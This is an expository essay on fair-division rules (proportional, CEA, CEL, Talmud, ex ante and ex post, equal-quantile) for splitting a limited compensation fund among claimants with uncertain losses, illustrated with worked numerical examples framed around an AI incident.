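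The first demand ensures that b is no greater than a. The weight α is b/a, so it measures how much an uncertain dollar counts compared with a certain one. With a fund of 90 and a weight of one half, the administrator pays about 43 cents for each certain dollar and 21 cents for each uncertain one.

The three requirements don't determine α, so somebody still has to decide how much an uncertain dollar of loss should count. Most of the result comes from the requirement about merging, which excludes constrained equal awards (CEA), constrained equal losses (CEL) and the Talmud rule even when the exact losses are known. Anyone who prefers one of those rules must therefore reject the requirement. Still, it has some practical value for a fund whose claimants include corporate groups, since a group could otherwise increase its payout by combining its claims or splitting them among subsidiaries.

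### Calculating a range of awards

A single compromise figure hides how much an award depends on facts that nobody knows yet. The 2013 paper by Branzei and colleagues keeps the uncertainty and gives each claimant a range of awards. The lowest award comes from setting the claimant's own loss at its floor and everyone else's at their ceilings. The highest comes from the opposite assumption, with the claimant's own loss at its ceiling and the others at their floors. If f is the ordinary rule, claimant i's range of awards is

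[f(E; own floor, others' ceilings), f(E; own ceiling, others' floors)].

A's proportional award from the fund of 90 ranges from 6.4 to 25.7. It is lowest if A lost 20, B lost 100 and C lost 160, because A's share is then 20/280 of the fund. It is highest if A lost 40, B lost 40 and C lost 60, because A's share is then 40/140. The same calculation for the other claimants and rules gives the following ranges.

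| Rule | A | B | C | Low ends added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.4 to 25.7 | 15 to 50 | 27 to 65.5 | 48.4 |
| CEA | 20 to 30 | 30 to 35 | 30 to 35 | 80 |
| CEL | 0 to 23.3 | 0 to 65 | 23.3 to 90 | 23.3 |
| Talmud | 10 to 23.3 | 20 to 50 | 30 to 60 | 60 |

Branzei and colleagues prove that these ranges contain the rule's award whatever the true losses turn out to be. The proof relies on only two properties, which all four rules have. A claimant's award never falls when their own claim rises, and it never rises when someone else's claim rises. Both extreme cases are possible, so a narrower range would leave out some possible awards.

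The ranges limit what each claimant can receive, but they don't determine how much the administrator should pay. Under the proportional rule, the lowest possible awards add up to 48.4 and the highest to 141.2, while the fund holds 90. The lowest awards don't use up the fund because they can't all occur together. A receives 6.4 only if B's and C's losses are at the top of their ranges, but B receives 15 only if its own loss is at the bottom of its range.

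Ordinary rules must pay out exactly E, the amount in the fund. Branzei and colleagues relax this condition when awards are ranges, so that E need only lie between the total of the low ends and the total of the high ends. If both totals had to equal E, every award would shrink to a single number, even though no one had learned more about the losses.

To make payments, the administrator must turn each range of payoffs into a definite amount. Branzei, Tijs and Gok propose two procedures for doing this once people know the total to be shared. An older approach, which Li and colleagues describe, starts with a range for each claimant's fair share and uses fairness requirements to choose one share from each range. It works when the lowest shares add up to no more than the whole fund and the highest add up to no less, as they always do here.

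One simple choice would be to set every award the same fraction of the way from the claimant's low end to their high end. Under the proportional rule, that fraction is about 45 percent, and the awards are 15.1, 30.7 and 44.2. The midpoint method gives 12.9, 30 and 47.1, so the extra calculation doesn't change the payments much. The ranges may be more useful before the final division, when an administrator could, for instance, pay the low ends as interim payments.

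They also help in choosing a rule. Under CEA, B and C will each receive between 30 and 35, even though the estimates of C's loss span 100. Under CEL, B could receive anything from 0 to 65. CEA's narrower range is a considerable advantage if accurate assessments would be expensive or take years. But C can't receive more than 35 under CEA, even if it lost 160.

### Turning ranges into a game

In the bankruptcy game, a group's worth is what remains of the fund after everyone outside the group receives their full claims. When the claims are ranges, this worth is a range too. Dimitrov, Tijs and Branzei (2003) introduced these games in *Shapley-like values for interval bankruptcy games* and studied two versions of the Shapley value for them. A group's worth is lowest when the outsiders' losses are at the top of their ranges, and highest when they are at the bottom. With the fund of 90, the game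 is as follows.

| Group | Lowest worth | Highest worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 30 |
| A and B | 0 | 30 |
| A and C | 0 | 50 |
| B and C | 50 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 90 |

Branzei and colleagues prove that the theorem about which rules come from the bankruptcy game also holds when claims are ranges. A rule for ranges comes from the game if and only if cutting every floor or ceiling above E down to E leaves every range of awards unchanged.

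The argument follows the one for known claims, including the step that derives the reduced claims from the game. Together, B and C are worth between 50 and 70, so A's claim must be between 20 and 40. A and C together are worth between 0 and 50, so B's claim must be between 40 and 90. B's actual claim could be as high as 100, but the game leaves out the last 10.

The Talmud rule passes this test because A's lowest award is still 10 if the administrator reduces B's and C's ceilings to 90. The proportional rule fails because A's lowest award rises from 6.4 to 9. Under the Talmud rule, assessors therefore don't need to decide whether C might have lost 100 or 160.

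The proportional rule fails the test, but it is still connected to these games. *Bankruptcy problems with interval uncertainty* (Branzei and Gok, 2008) extends the rule to ranges in a different way and shows that the resulting awards lie in the interval core of a related game. The core of a game contains the divisions that give every group at least its worth.

### When the fund is uncertain too

The administrator may also know only a range for the fund, E. To find a claimant's lowest award, the administrator combines the smallest fund with the claimant's own floor and the others' ceilings. The highest award uses the largest fund, the claimant's own ceiling and the others' floors. If the fund in the example could be anywhere between 60 and 90, A's proportional award would be between 4.3 and 25.7. Branzei and colleagues show that these ranges still contain every possible award and are as narrow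 as they can be.

The connection with the game no longer holds. A counterexample compares two cases, each with two claimants and a fund between 6 and 8. The second claimant is owed between 2 and 3 in both cases. Only the first claimant's range differs, from between 6 and 7 in one case to between 6 and 7.5 in the other.

| | First claimant owed 6 to 7 | First claimant owed 6 to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
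| Worth of the first claimant | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Worth of the second claimant | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Worth of both together | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Talmud award to the first claimant | 4.5 to 6.5 | 4.5 to 6.75 |
| Talmud award to the second claimant | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 |

The two games are identical, but the first claimant's highest award is 6.5 in one case and 6.75 in the other. A formula that uses only the game would give the same award in both cases, so the Talmud rule's ranges can't be computed from the game alone.

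The difference comes from combining each claim with different sizes of fund. The first claimant's ceiling affects the game only through the second claimant's lowest worth, which is calculated from the smallest fund, 6. A ceiling of either 7 or 7.5 would use up all of that fund. The first claimant's highest award is calculated from the largest fund, 8. The first claimant concedes 1 of that to the second if the claim is 7, but only 0.5 if it is 7.5, so the ceiling changes the award. This couldn't happen with a fixed fund, because a ceiling too large to affect the game would also be too large to affect the Talmud award.

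In *Interval Game Theoretic Division Rules*, Brânzei, Dall'Aglio and Tijs (2008) set out to extend the theorem to uncertain funds as well. In *Allocation Rules Incorporating Interval Uncertainty*, Branzei and Dall'Aglio (2009) concentrated on an easier problem, in which the claims are known exactly and only the fund is uncertain.

The counterexample matters more to theorists than to a fund's administrator, who can calculate the awards directly from the claims. But it does mean the administrator shouldn't save work by cutting a claimant's ceiling to the fund's lowest possible value. In the second case, cutting the first claimant's ceiling from 7.5 to 6 would lower that claimant's highest award from 6.75 to 6.

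### Paying the floors first

Li and colleagues go back to definite awards, but they keep the certain part of each claim separate from the uncertain part. They call a problem "strict" if the fund is smaller than the total of the floors, "trivial" if it is larger than the total of the ceilings, and "normal" otherwise. The fund of 150 therefore gives a normal problem, and the fund of 90 gives a strict one.

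In a normal problem, the administrator pays everyone their floor and then treats the width of each range, the ceiling minus the floor, as a claim on the remaining money:

award = floor + f(E − total of the floors; widths).

The floors use up 120 of the 150 in the fund, leaving a residual of 30. The widths are 20 for A, 60 for B and 100 for C. If f is the Talmud rule, the administrator first compares the residual with half of each width (10, 30 and 50). An equal split gives everyone 10, which is within those limits. Adding 10 to each floor gives awards of 30 for A, 50 for B and 70 for C.

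If f is the adjusted proportional rule, the administrator first reduces every width above 30 to 30. The widths become 20, 30 and 30, and dividing the residual in proportion to these widths gives 7.5, 11.25 and 11.25. The total awards are 27.5, 51.25 and 71.25.

| Method, with a fund of 150 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, Talmud rule | 15 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Midpoints, proportional rule | 21.4 | 50 | 78.6 |
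| Floors first, Talmud rule | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Floors first, adjusted proportional rule | 27.5 | 51.25 | 71.25 |
| Floors first, simple proportional rule | 23.3 | 50 | 76.7 |

Paying the floors first doubles A's award under the Talmud rule. C loses 17.5 because most of its claim is uncertain, and the uncertain parts of all the claims now share a residual of only 30. Li and colleagues also describe a version based on random arrival, but they define it only when the residual is at least as large as the widest range. That condition fails here because C's range is more than three times the residual.

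The choice of rule matters less when the floors use up most of the fund. In one of the paper's examples, a fund of 100 faces claims of 20 to 24, 30 to 32 and 40 to 48. The floors total 90, and each claimant's award differs by at most a third of a unit between the three versions.

Four axioms lead to the adjusted proportional version and no other:

- Claimants with identical ranges receive the same award.
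- Cutting a ceiling down to what would remain after paying everyone else's floor changes nothing. For C, this would be 150 − 60 = 90.
- Awards stay the same if claimants first take their minimum right, which is either their floor or whatever would remain after paying all the others' ceilings, whichever is larger.
- Splitting one claim into several doesn't affect the other claimants. This applies only when no claimant's minimum right is above their floor and no ceiling is above the fund.

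The Talmud version follows from a different set of three properties. The first is consistency for pairs. For example, if A and B pool the 80 they receive together and apply the method again, they still get 30 and 50. The second is that when there are only two claimants, each must receive at least their floor plus half of their width or half of the residual, whichever is smaller.

The third is self-duality: building up from the floors and working down from the ceilings must give the same result. The floors and ceilings together total 420, so the dual of a fund of 150 is one of 420 − 150 = 270. The Talmud version divides 270 into 30, 90 and 150. Subtracting each share from that claimant's floor plus ceiling gives 60 − 30 = 30 for A, 140 − 90 = 50 for B and 220 − 150 = 70 for C, the same amounts they receive from the fund of 150.

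These axioms assume rather than show that certain losses should come before uncertain ones, because Li and colleagues require every award in a normal problem to lie between the floor and the ceiling. A good argument for this priority is that the fund shouldn't leave a proven loss unpaid to pay for one that may not exist. But if the losses turn out to be at their ceilings of 40, 100 and 160, the ordinary Talmud rule would have given A 20, B 50 and C 80. A keeps an extra 10 at C's expense only because A's loss was easier to measure.

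When the fund can cover every ceiling, Li and colleagues would pay everyone their ceiling, because they interpret it as the claimant's "utmost expectation". But an accident victim is entitled only to what they lost. With a fund of 350, A would receive 40 even if its loss was only 20. It would make more sense to pay the floors and keep the rest until assessors knew more.

### When the fund can't cover the floors

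With the fund of 90, the administrator can't begin by paying every claimant's floor. Li and colleagues replace each floor with a "lower security", which is the amount left for a claimant after all the others are paid their floors, or zero if nothing is left. A's lower security is zero because B's and C's floors total 100. B's is 90 − 80 = 10 and C's is 90 − 60 = 30.

The ranges are now 0 to 40, 10 to 100 and 30 to 160, and the new floors total only 40. The method for a normal problem then works as before. The Talmud version divides the remaining 50 equally and adds each share to the floors, giving totals of 16.7 for A, 26.7 for B and 46.7 for C. The adjusted proportional version gives totals of 14.3, 27.9 and 47.9.

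This step has a serious flaw, because it can reduce a claimant's award when the fund grows. None of the ordinary rules does this. If the fund held only 60, every lower security would be zero, and the Talmud version would divide all 60 equally, giving A 20. Adding 30 to the fund would reduce A's award to 16.7, because the extra money raises B's and C's lower securities by 40 in total and leaves less to share among all three. The adjusted proportional version has the same problem, although A's award falls only from 15 to 14.3.

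An administrator could avoid this by applying an ordinary rule to the floors alone until the fund can cover them, and dividing only the money above 120 according to the widths. With the Talmud rule, a fund of 90 would then pay 10, 30 and 50. No award would fall as the fund grew, and the awards would equal the floors when the fund reached 120. The uncertain part of every claim would rank behind the certain part, like junior debt, so it would matter a great deal how assessors set the floors.

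### Who sets the floors and ceilings?

Li and colleagues call the floor a claimant's "least demand", which suggests that claimants choose their own ranges. In a compensation fund, victims could then turn uncertain losses into guaranteed payments by raising their floors. They might also inflate their ceilings, but with the fund of 150, raising C's ceiling wouldn't change any award under either floors-first version that Li and colleagues characterise.

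It seems better for independent assessors to set the ranges from evidence. The floor could be the claimant's documented losses, such as repair bills, and the ceiling could be the largest loss consistent with the evidence. But assessors must also decide how cautious to be. Suppose B's assessor is unusually cautious and reports a range of 20 to 120 instead of 40 to 100. The midpoint is still 70, so the midpoint method pays the same as before. Under the Talmud version of the floors-first method, the awards change from 30, 50 and 70 to 30, 40 and 80. This moves 10 million dollars from B to C, even though nobody has learned anything new about B's loss. The fund would need all assessors to follow the same written standard.

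Assessors may also find it hard to give sharp limits. Li and colleagues represent vague estimates as fuzzy intervals, which describe how well each possible value fits a phrase such as "about 31". In one example, 31 fits perfectly, and the fit falls steadily to zero at 29 and 33. They then average the lower and upper limits over every degree of fit, which gives a range of 30 to 32. This uses more of what the assessor knows, but the loss could still be below the floor of 30, at 29.5 for example. A fund that pays floors first would then guarantee a claimant money they might not have lost.

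A fund is hardest to divide when a victim's loss could be as low as zero. Suppose an incident leaves one company with a repair bill of exactly 70 and another with stolen data that criminals may or may not use. The second company could lose anything from 0 to 140, and the fund holds 70.

| Method | Known loss of 70 | Loss between 0 and 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, proportional rule | 35 | 35 |
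| Weight of 1/4 on the ceilings, proportional rule | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Range of proportional awards | 23.3 to 70 | 0 to 46.7 |
| Floors first | 70 | 0 |

Paying the floors first gives the second company nothing, even if it later loses 140, because its floor is zero. Under the method of Pham and colleagues, it receives money only if its ceiling is given some weight. The company whose failure may have had another cause also has a floor of zero, because its claim could be worth nothing, however strong the evidence that the incident was responsible.

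How fair this treatment is depends on why the floor is zero. If a claimant failed to keep records, ranking them behind claimants with receipts is reasonable and encourages better evidence. But some kinds of harm take years to appear, and their victims would always come last for reasons they couldn't control. An administrator could hold back part of the fund for them, or use compromise claims with a substantial weight on the ceilings. Both options leave some losses that are certain unpaid in order to cover losses that may never happen, and the administrator can't tell from the ranges alone how likely those are.

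## How can a fund be divided when losses have known probabilities?

Knowing the probability of each possible loss doesn't settle how to divide the money. Suppose a fund holds $60 million and has two claimants. Claimant A has certainly lost $60 million. Claimant B has an equal chance of losing nothing or $120 million, depending on whether criminals use its stolen data. The administrator has to pay now and can't correct the payments later. Both claimants have an expected loss of $60 million, but there are reasonable arguments for paying them equally and for paying A twice as much as B.

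### Expected claims or average awards

An ex ante ("from before") rule replaces each uncertain claim with its expected value and divides the fund as if those values were the actual claims. Both claims become 60, so the proportional rule pays each victim 30.

An ex post rule divides the fund separately for every possible outcome and pays each claimant their average award. If B loses nothing, A gets the whole 60. If B loses 120, the claims total 180 and the fund covers a third of each, so A gets 20 and B gets 40. The averages are 40 for A and 20 for B.

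If f is an ordinary division rule and p is the probability of each outcome, the two formulas are

- ex ante award = f(E; sum of p × claims)
- ex post award = sum of p × f(E; claims).

Both rules pay before anyone knows the outcome. The ex post rule pays each claimant the average of what they would receive if the fund could wait until losses were known. B receives less under this rule because B has a claim only when total claims are highest and the fund pays 33 cents on the dollar. A has the same claim in either case and collects it in full half the time.

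The gap between the two methods depends on the division rule.

| Division rule | Ex ante (A, B) | Ex post (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30, 30 | 40, 20 |
| CEA | 30, 30 | 45, 15 |
| CEL | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Talmud | 30, 30 | 45, 15 |

Under constrained equal losses (CEL), B takes the entire fund if it loses 120, which exactly offsets getting nothing otherwise.

Ertemel (2013), in *Essays on Fair Division and Social Choice*, derives both proportional versions from No Advantageous Reallocation, which broadly means that claimants can't gain by shifting claims among themselves. Both versions have this kind of justification, so choosing between them requires a different reason.

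Chatterjee, Ertemel and Kumar (2023), in *Rationing rules for risky claims*, offer one axiom for ex ante rules and another for ex post rules. Under the ex ante axiom, "No Penalty for Risk", a rule shouldn't penalise a claimant when their certain loss becomes risky and nothing else changes. If B had certainly lost 60, the proportional rule would give it 30. The ex post version gives it only 20 because its loss is a gamble with an average of 60.

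The axiom for ex post rules, "Indifference to Independent Combination of Gambles", applies to a claimant who cares only about their average award. Roughly, the claimant should be indifferent between facing the uncertain problem as a whole and facing a set of separate gambles, each of which leads either to a problem with known claims or to an empty fund. B's first gamble is a half chance of sharing the 60 when B's claim is 120, which is worth half of 40. The second is a half chance of sharing the 60 when B's claim is zero, which is worth nothing, so the total is 20. Hougaard and Moulin, in *Sharing the cost of risky projects*, use a similar condition, Independence of Timing, for people who split the cost of projects that may fail. It requires shares set beforehand to equal the expected value of the shares people would have paid afterwards.

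Chatterjee and colleagues also have a partial result that people generally prefer ex ante rules when the fund is small enough. In the example, the preference can't be unanimous, because both methods pay out 60 in total and any gain for B comes from A's share. It seems safer to treat the result as a reason claimants with risky losses will push for ex ante rules in a severe shortage than as evidence that everyone would vote for them.

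Ex ante rules are also much easier to run because they need only one number per claimant, whereas an ex post rule needs the probability of every combination of losses. With twenty claimants and two possible losses each, there are more than a million combinations, although an administrator could estimate the averages from a random sample of them.

### Paying for losses that never happen

Whichever version the administrator chooses, B may receive money for a loss it never suffers. In *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs*, Xue (2017) uses "waste" to mean the part of a payment that exceeds the recipient's actual need. Each dollar paid to B has a 50% chance of being wasted, and money paid to A is never wasted. Expected waste is therefore lowest when A receives all 60.

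Xue thinks minimising waste is too harsh, and gives an example with a fund of 48 and three claimants. The first certainly needs 50. The second has a 98 percent chance of needing 50, a 1 percent chance of needing nothing and a 1 percent chance of needing 100. The third is equally likely to need nothing or 100. Minimising waste gives the first claimant the whole fund, so the second gets nothing because of a 2 percent doubt. Dividing by expected claims, which are all 50, gives each claimant 16. Xue rejects this too, because it ignores how much riskier the third claim is.

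Xue's main axiom, "no domination", says that nobody should both receive more than another claimant and generate more expected waste, unless the other claimant already has the most they could need. Together with three more familiar requirements, it leads to rules that give each award a score based on the money paid and the expected waste, then make the scores as equal as possible. If the score is the sum of the two, the awards in Xue's example are about 18.1, 17.9 and 12.0, so a tiny doubt about the second claimant's losses now barely reduces their award.

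In the example with A and B, an award of x counts as x if it goes to A and as 1.5x if it goes to B. Making the two counted amounts equal gives A 36 and B 24. Counting each wasted dollar twice gives A 40 and B 20, which happens to match the ex post proportional rule. The axioms don't specify how heavily to count wasted dollars.

Xue's rules may suit compensation poorly for two reasons. First, when every claim is certain, they reduce to constrained equal awards (CEA), so a fund that adopts them for their treatment of risk also accepts equal payments for very unequal losses. Second, Xue has in mind resources such as rescue teams and network capacity, which may be hard to reassign. A compensation fund, by contrast, could demand money back from an overpaid company, though recovering it from thousands of small firms might cost more than it was worth.

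### An equal chance of full payment

Another approach gives every claimant the same probability of full payment. *Equal-quantile rules in resource allocation with uncertain needs* (Long, Sethuraman and Xue, 2021) proposes a family of rules that do this. A claimant's q-quantile is the amount that covers their loss with probability q. The administrator raises q from zero until the claimants' q-quantiles add up to the whole fund, then pays each claimant their q-quantile.

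Suppose A's loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, B's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the fund holds 75. The q-quantiles are 40 + 20q for A and 100q for B. They add up to 75 when

40 + 120q = 75,

so q is about 0.29. A receives 45.8 and B receives 29.2, although both have an average loss of 50, and each has a 29 percent chance of full payment. Paying 37.5 each, in proportion to expected claims, would give A no chance at all, because A lost at least 40.

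Equal quantiles also waste less, about 5.1 in expectation compared with 7.0 if each claimant receives 37.5. Expected unpaid loss falls by the same 1.9, since every dollar that isn't overpaid covers somebody's actual loss.

These rules have an upper limit on q, which Long and colleagues call λ. If the fund can pay everyone their λ-quantile, it does so and keeps the rest. With λ at 0.8 and a fund of 150, A would get 56, B would get 80, and 14 would stay in the fund. Setting λ means deciding how bad it is to overpay someone compared with underpaying them. In slides on the paper, Long and colleagues give the formula

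λ = cost of a dollar underpaid / (cost of a dollar underpaid + cost of a dollar overpaid).

To see where it comes from, suppose an award already covers the loss with probability q. Another dollar would be wasted with probability q and useful with probability 1 − q. It is worth paying as long as 1 − q times the cost of underpayment exceeds q times the cost of overpayment, and the two products are equal when q = λ. A λ of 0.8 therefore treats underpayment as four times as bad as overpayment. A shopkeeper deciding how many newspapers to order faces the same calculation, because nobody will buy the leftover copies tomorrow.

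In the 2019 version of the paper, only this family of rules satisfies four axioms. Three resemble requirements for known claims: small changes in the problem must not cause jumps in the awards, the rule must be consistent, and a claimant whose possible losses are higher across the board must receive more. The fourth, ordinality, is much stronger. If a common shock transforms everyone's possible losses, the awards must follow the same transformation, even if it stretches large losses more than small ones.

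Ordinality is hard to accept for compensation because it makes the size of a shortfall irrelevant. In the example, A and B have the same chance of full payment, but A's average unpaid loss is 5 and B's is 25. Equalising the probability of full payment may be right if what matters is whether a hospital can reopen. But for most victims, recovering 90 percent is far better than recovering 30 percent, and equalising the chance of full payment does not account for that difference.

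The rules also require every amount between a claimant's lowest and highest loss to be possible. A loss of either zero or 120 doesn't meet this requirement. Any award to B from zero up to just below 120 gives it the same 50 percent chance of full payment, so there is nothing to equalise. Minimising the same costs of overpayment and underpayment would give the entire fund of 60 to A.

### Deals made before the outcome is known

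So far the administrator has fixed one award per claimant. A fund could instead announce a rule now and apply it once the claims and the money are known. Claimants' awards would then be uncertain, and some claimants might prefer to make a different deal with one another in advance.

*Stochastic bankruptcy games* (Habis and Herings, 2013) studies whether groups of claimants would break away from a division when both the fund and the claims may be random. Groups can form before or after the outcome is known. A group that breaks away can share only what would be left, if anything, after everyone else's claims were paid in full. Nobody can make a binding promise, so a group's deal is credible only if no smaller group within it would want to abandon it, either immediately or once the outcome is known. A set of awards is stable if no group, at either stage, has a credible deal that makes all its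 members better off. Game theorists call the stable sets of awards the weak sequential core.

Once the outcome is known, every ordinary division rule is stable. No one outside a group receives more than their claim, so the group's members already hold at least as much as they could get by leaving. Problems arise before the outcome is known. Habis and Herings use the Talmud's example of three widows, who are owed 100, 200 and 300, and suppose that the estate is equally likely to be 100, 200 or 300. The widows are averse to risk, so an extra coin is worth more to them when they have little.

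| Estate | Talmud rule | A deal all three prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 25, 25, 50 |
| 200 | 50, 75, 75 | 40, 75, 85 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 70, 110, 120 |

The third widow gives up 30 from the largest estate in return for more from the smaller ones. Her average falls from 86 to 85, but her income varies much less. The other two accept more variation for a slightly higher average. Habis and Herings find similar deals under the proportional rule, the adjusted proportional rule, CEL and random arrival, and conclude that only CEA is stable among the rules they test.

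CEA is stable because it already shares the risk as evenly as possible. A deal that paid someone more than their claim would not be credible, because the others would refuse to honour it once the losses were known. The victims therefore have nothing to gain by trading with each other.

The theorem assumes that all claimants agree on the probabilities and have the same attitude to money. These are strong assumptions for a group that might include an insurer, a hospital and a family. The instability of the other rules also depends on claimants being averse to risk. If every claimant cared only about their average award, all of these rules would be stable, because a group that made its own deal would have no more money to share than before and so could not make all its members better off.

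The model also assumes that a claimant's satisfaction depends only on the award, not on the size of the loss, which seems more doubtful for victims. Under this assumption, someone who lost 300 and received 100 is as content as someone who lost 100 and received 100. If people care instead about what they have left after both the loss and the award, sharing risk evenly means making their unpaid losses equal, which points towards CEL. Boonen (2019) studies a related setting, where customers buy cover from an insurer that may default. It finds that the market settles on CEL for dividing the insurer's remaining assets if nobody can force customers with small losses to pay a levy afterwards.

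I don't think the stability result is a good reason to choose CEA for an AI compensation fund. Accident victims can't take their part of the money out of the fund, and the choice between equal awards and equal losses depends on what we assume victims care about.

### Losses the incident may not have caused

For the firm that closed three months after its accounts were corrupted, the size of the loss is known, but its cause is uncertain. If the firm lost 120 and there is an even chance that the incident was responsible, its claim has the same form as B's. An ex ante rule multiplies the loss by the probability that the incident caused it, which gives the firm a claim of 60.

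Civil courts commonly use a threshold instead. A claimant who shows that the incident more likely than not caused the loss recovers in full, and other claimants get nothing. Suppose 40 firms each lost $1 million, certainly because of the incident. Another 100 firms also lost $1 million each, but there is only a 40 percent chance in each case that the incident caused the loss. The fund holds $30 million and pays proportionally.

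| Treatment of the doubtful claims | Each certain victim | Each doubtful claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | $214,000 | $214,000 |
| Discount them to 40 percent | $375,000 | $150,000 |
| Reject them | $750,000 | $0 |

About 40 of the doubtful firms are probably real victims. The threshold gives them nothing, while counting every claim in full gives about $13 million to unharmed firms. The discount is a compromise that divides the money equally between the two groups, which probably contain about the same number of real victims. It still pays about $9 million to firms with no valid claim, and each real victim among the doubtful firms gets much less than a victim with better evidence.

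Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, observe that fairness on average is especially compelling when the same decision recurs often. Under the discount, an insurer with hundreds of doubtful claims would receive about its fair share overall. A firm that closed has only one claim, so overpayments on other claims can't offset its underpayment.

The discount may also have no effect if the fund then applies CEA, because an equal share of the $30 million is $214,000 for each of the 140 firms, which is less than even the discounted claims of $400,000. Doubtful claimants would then receive as much as certain victims. Averaging the CEA awards over the possible outcomes avoids this. If the causes of the losses are unrelated, each certain victim receives about $376,000 and each doubtful claimant about $149,000.

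Doubt about causation may never be resolved, unlike doubt about whether criminals will use stolen data. This weakens the case for imitating a fund that waits to learn the facts, and makes the ex ante discount look more natural for such claims.

### Losses with a common cause

The 100 doubtful claims may depend on separate facts, such as how much debt each firm already had. The number of valid claims would then very probably be between 30 and 50, so the administrator could estimate the total fairly well before investigating any of them. Alternatively, all the doubtful claims may depend on one fact, such as whether the faulty agent could have altered payroll records, in which case either all of them are valid or none are.

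The ex ante awards are the same in both cases because the expected claims don't change, but the ex post proportional awards change considerably. If the doubtful claims are either all valid or all invalid, the fund pays everyone $214,000 when they are valid and pays only the certain victims, $750,000 each, when they are not. These outcomes have probabilities of 40 and 60 percent, so the expected award is about $536,000 for each certain victim and $86,000 for each doubtful claimant. The doubtful claimants lose more than 40 percent of their expected award because each of their claims is valid only when the other 99 are too.

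Equal-quantile rules also ignore how claimants' losses are related. *Parametric rationing with uncertain needs* (Long and Xue, 2019) describes a wider class of rules that includes them, all of which consider only the probabilities of each claim taken separately. With the fund of 75, the equal-quantile rule gives A 45.8 and B 29.2 however their losses are related. The chance that neither is fully paid is 50 percent if the losses are independent and 71 percent if they rise and fall together.

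A common cause of the losses also limits what any division rule can achieve. *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu, 1996) distinguishes individual risks, which people can pool through mutual insurance, from collective risks, which need securities that pay out in particular states of the world. A large group of victims can share unrelated losses with little uncertainty about the total. But if one faulty model causes all the losses, pooling them leaves the total just as uncertain, and extra money has to come from outside, for instance from a catastrophe bond.

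### When the probabilities aren't good enough

A method that uses probabilities can do more harm than good if the probabilities are guesses. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that B loses 120 range from 20 to 80 percent. B's expected loss is then between 24 and 96, and its ex ante proportional award from the fund of 60 is between 17 and 37. An administrator who announces an award of 30 is choosing one expert's estimate over another's. If differences between reasonable estimates change the awards this much, it would be more honest to treat the loss as a range without probabilities or to hold some money back.

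Ex ante rules need only each claimant's average loss. Equal-quantile rules need each claimant's whole loss distribution, and ex post rules also need information about how the losses are connected. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest that about two dozen observations may give a reasonable estimate of an average but not of a whole distribution. They had repair jobs in mind, and their own division rules aren't meant for money, but the point favours ex ante rules.

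Two dozen cases may still be far too few to estimate average damages, because a few enormous losses can dominate the average. If one firm in a hundred loses $1 billion and the others lose $1 million each, the average loss is about $11 million. But nearly four in five samples of 24 firms would include no billion-dollar loss and would average $1 million.

A fund with thousands of similar claims can estimate what share are valid by fully investigating a random sample. If it examines 400 doubtful claims and finds 160 valid, it can put the share at 40 percent, give or take about five points, and apply that figure to the rest. This works when the facts differ from firm to firm, but it doesn't give a probability for a single question that decides every claim at once.

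## How much can be paid before the damages are known?

Investigating claims takes time, and a small firm with corrupted accounting records may need money for next month's wages. Some victims may go out of business if the administrator waits for final figures. But if the administrator pays early and overestimates a claimant's damages, that claimant has to return the excess, and whatever they have already spent comes out of the other claimants' awards.

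Suppose the fund holds $90 million and the administrator immediately divides it in proportion to the midpoints of the three ranges. A gets $12.9 million, B gets $30 million and C gets $47.1 million. Two years later, the losses turn out to be $20 million for A, $100 million for B and $160 million for C. The fund can cover only 32 percent of those losses, so A should have received $6.4 million and has to return about half of its payment.

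Asbestos victims in the United States faced this problem on a much larger scale. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the parties who set up a $2.2 billion trust for people harmed by Manville's asbestos products had expected at most 100,000 claims over three decades. While the trust paid more than $1 billion to 30,000 claimants, it received 200,000 more claims, worth $5 billion to $6 billion.

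### Payments that nobody has to return

Branzei and colleagues calculate a range of awards for each claimant. The low end assumes that the claimant's own loss is at its floor and everyone else's is at its ceiling. Their paper is about final awards, but the administrator can also pay each claimant the low end immediately as an interim payment, and will never need it back provided the ranges are right and nobody else comes forward.

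The table shows the Talmud rule applied to the fund of 90. In each row, half of the total claims is more than 90, so the rule divides the fund equally, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim.

| Payment to | Assumed losses (A, B, C) | Half-claims | Division of the fund | Safe payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 100, 160 | 10, 50, 80 | 10, 40, 40 | 10 |
| B | 40, 40, 160 | 20, 20, 80 | 20, 20, 50 | 20 |
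| C | 40, 100, 60 | 20, 50, 30 | 20, 40, 30 | 30 |

The administrator can pay out 60 and must hold back 30. The fund can always cover the safe payments, because no claimant's safe payment is more than they would get if every loss were at its floor.

The same argument works for the fund of 150 if the rule pays everyone in full whenever there is enough money.

| Rule | Safe payments from 90 | Safe payments from 150 |
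|---|---|---|
| CEA | 80 | 115 |
| Talmud | 60 | 73.3 |
| Proportional | 48.4 | 80.7 |
| CEL | 23.3 | 53.3 |

Constrained equal awards allows the largest early payments because one claimant's large loss reduces the others' awards only a little. B can safely receive 30 from the fund of 90 even if C lost 160. Under constrained equal losses, C would take the whole fund if it lost 160 and the other two lost 40 each, so B can't safely receive anything early. The proportional rule is in between, since each extra dollar of C's loss reduces B's share slightly.

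The Talmud rule allows larger early payments than the proportional rule from the smaller fund and smaller ones from the larger fund. In the worst cases for A, B and C, claims total 280, 240 and 200, so the rule works like CEA with a fund of 90 and like CEL with a fund of 150.

Large safe payments are an advantage, but C gets little of the benefit. With the fund of 90, C's safe payment is 30 under CEA and 27 under the proportional rule. CEA can pay quickly mainly because its awards match losses less closely.

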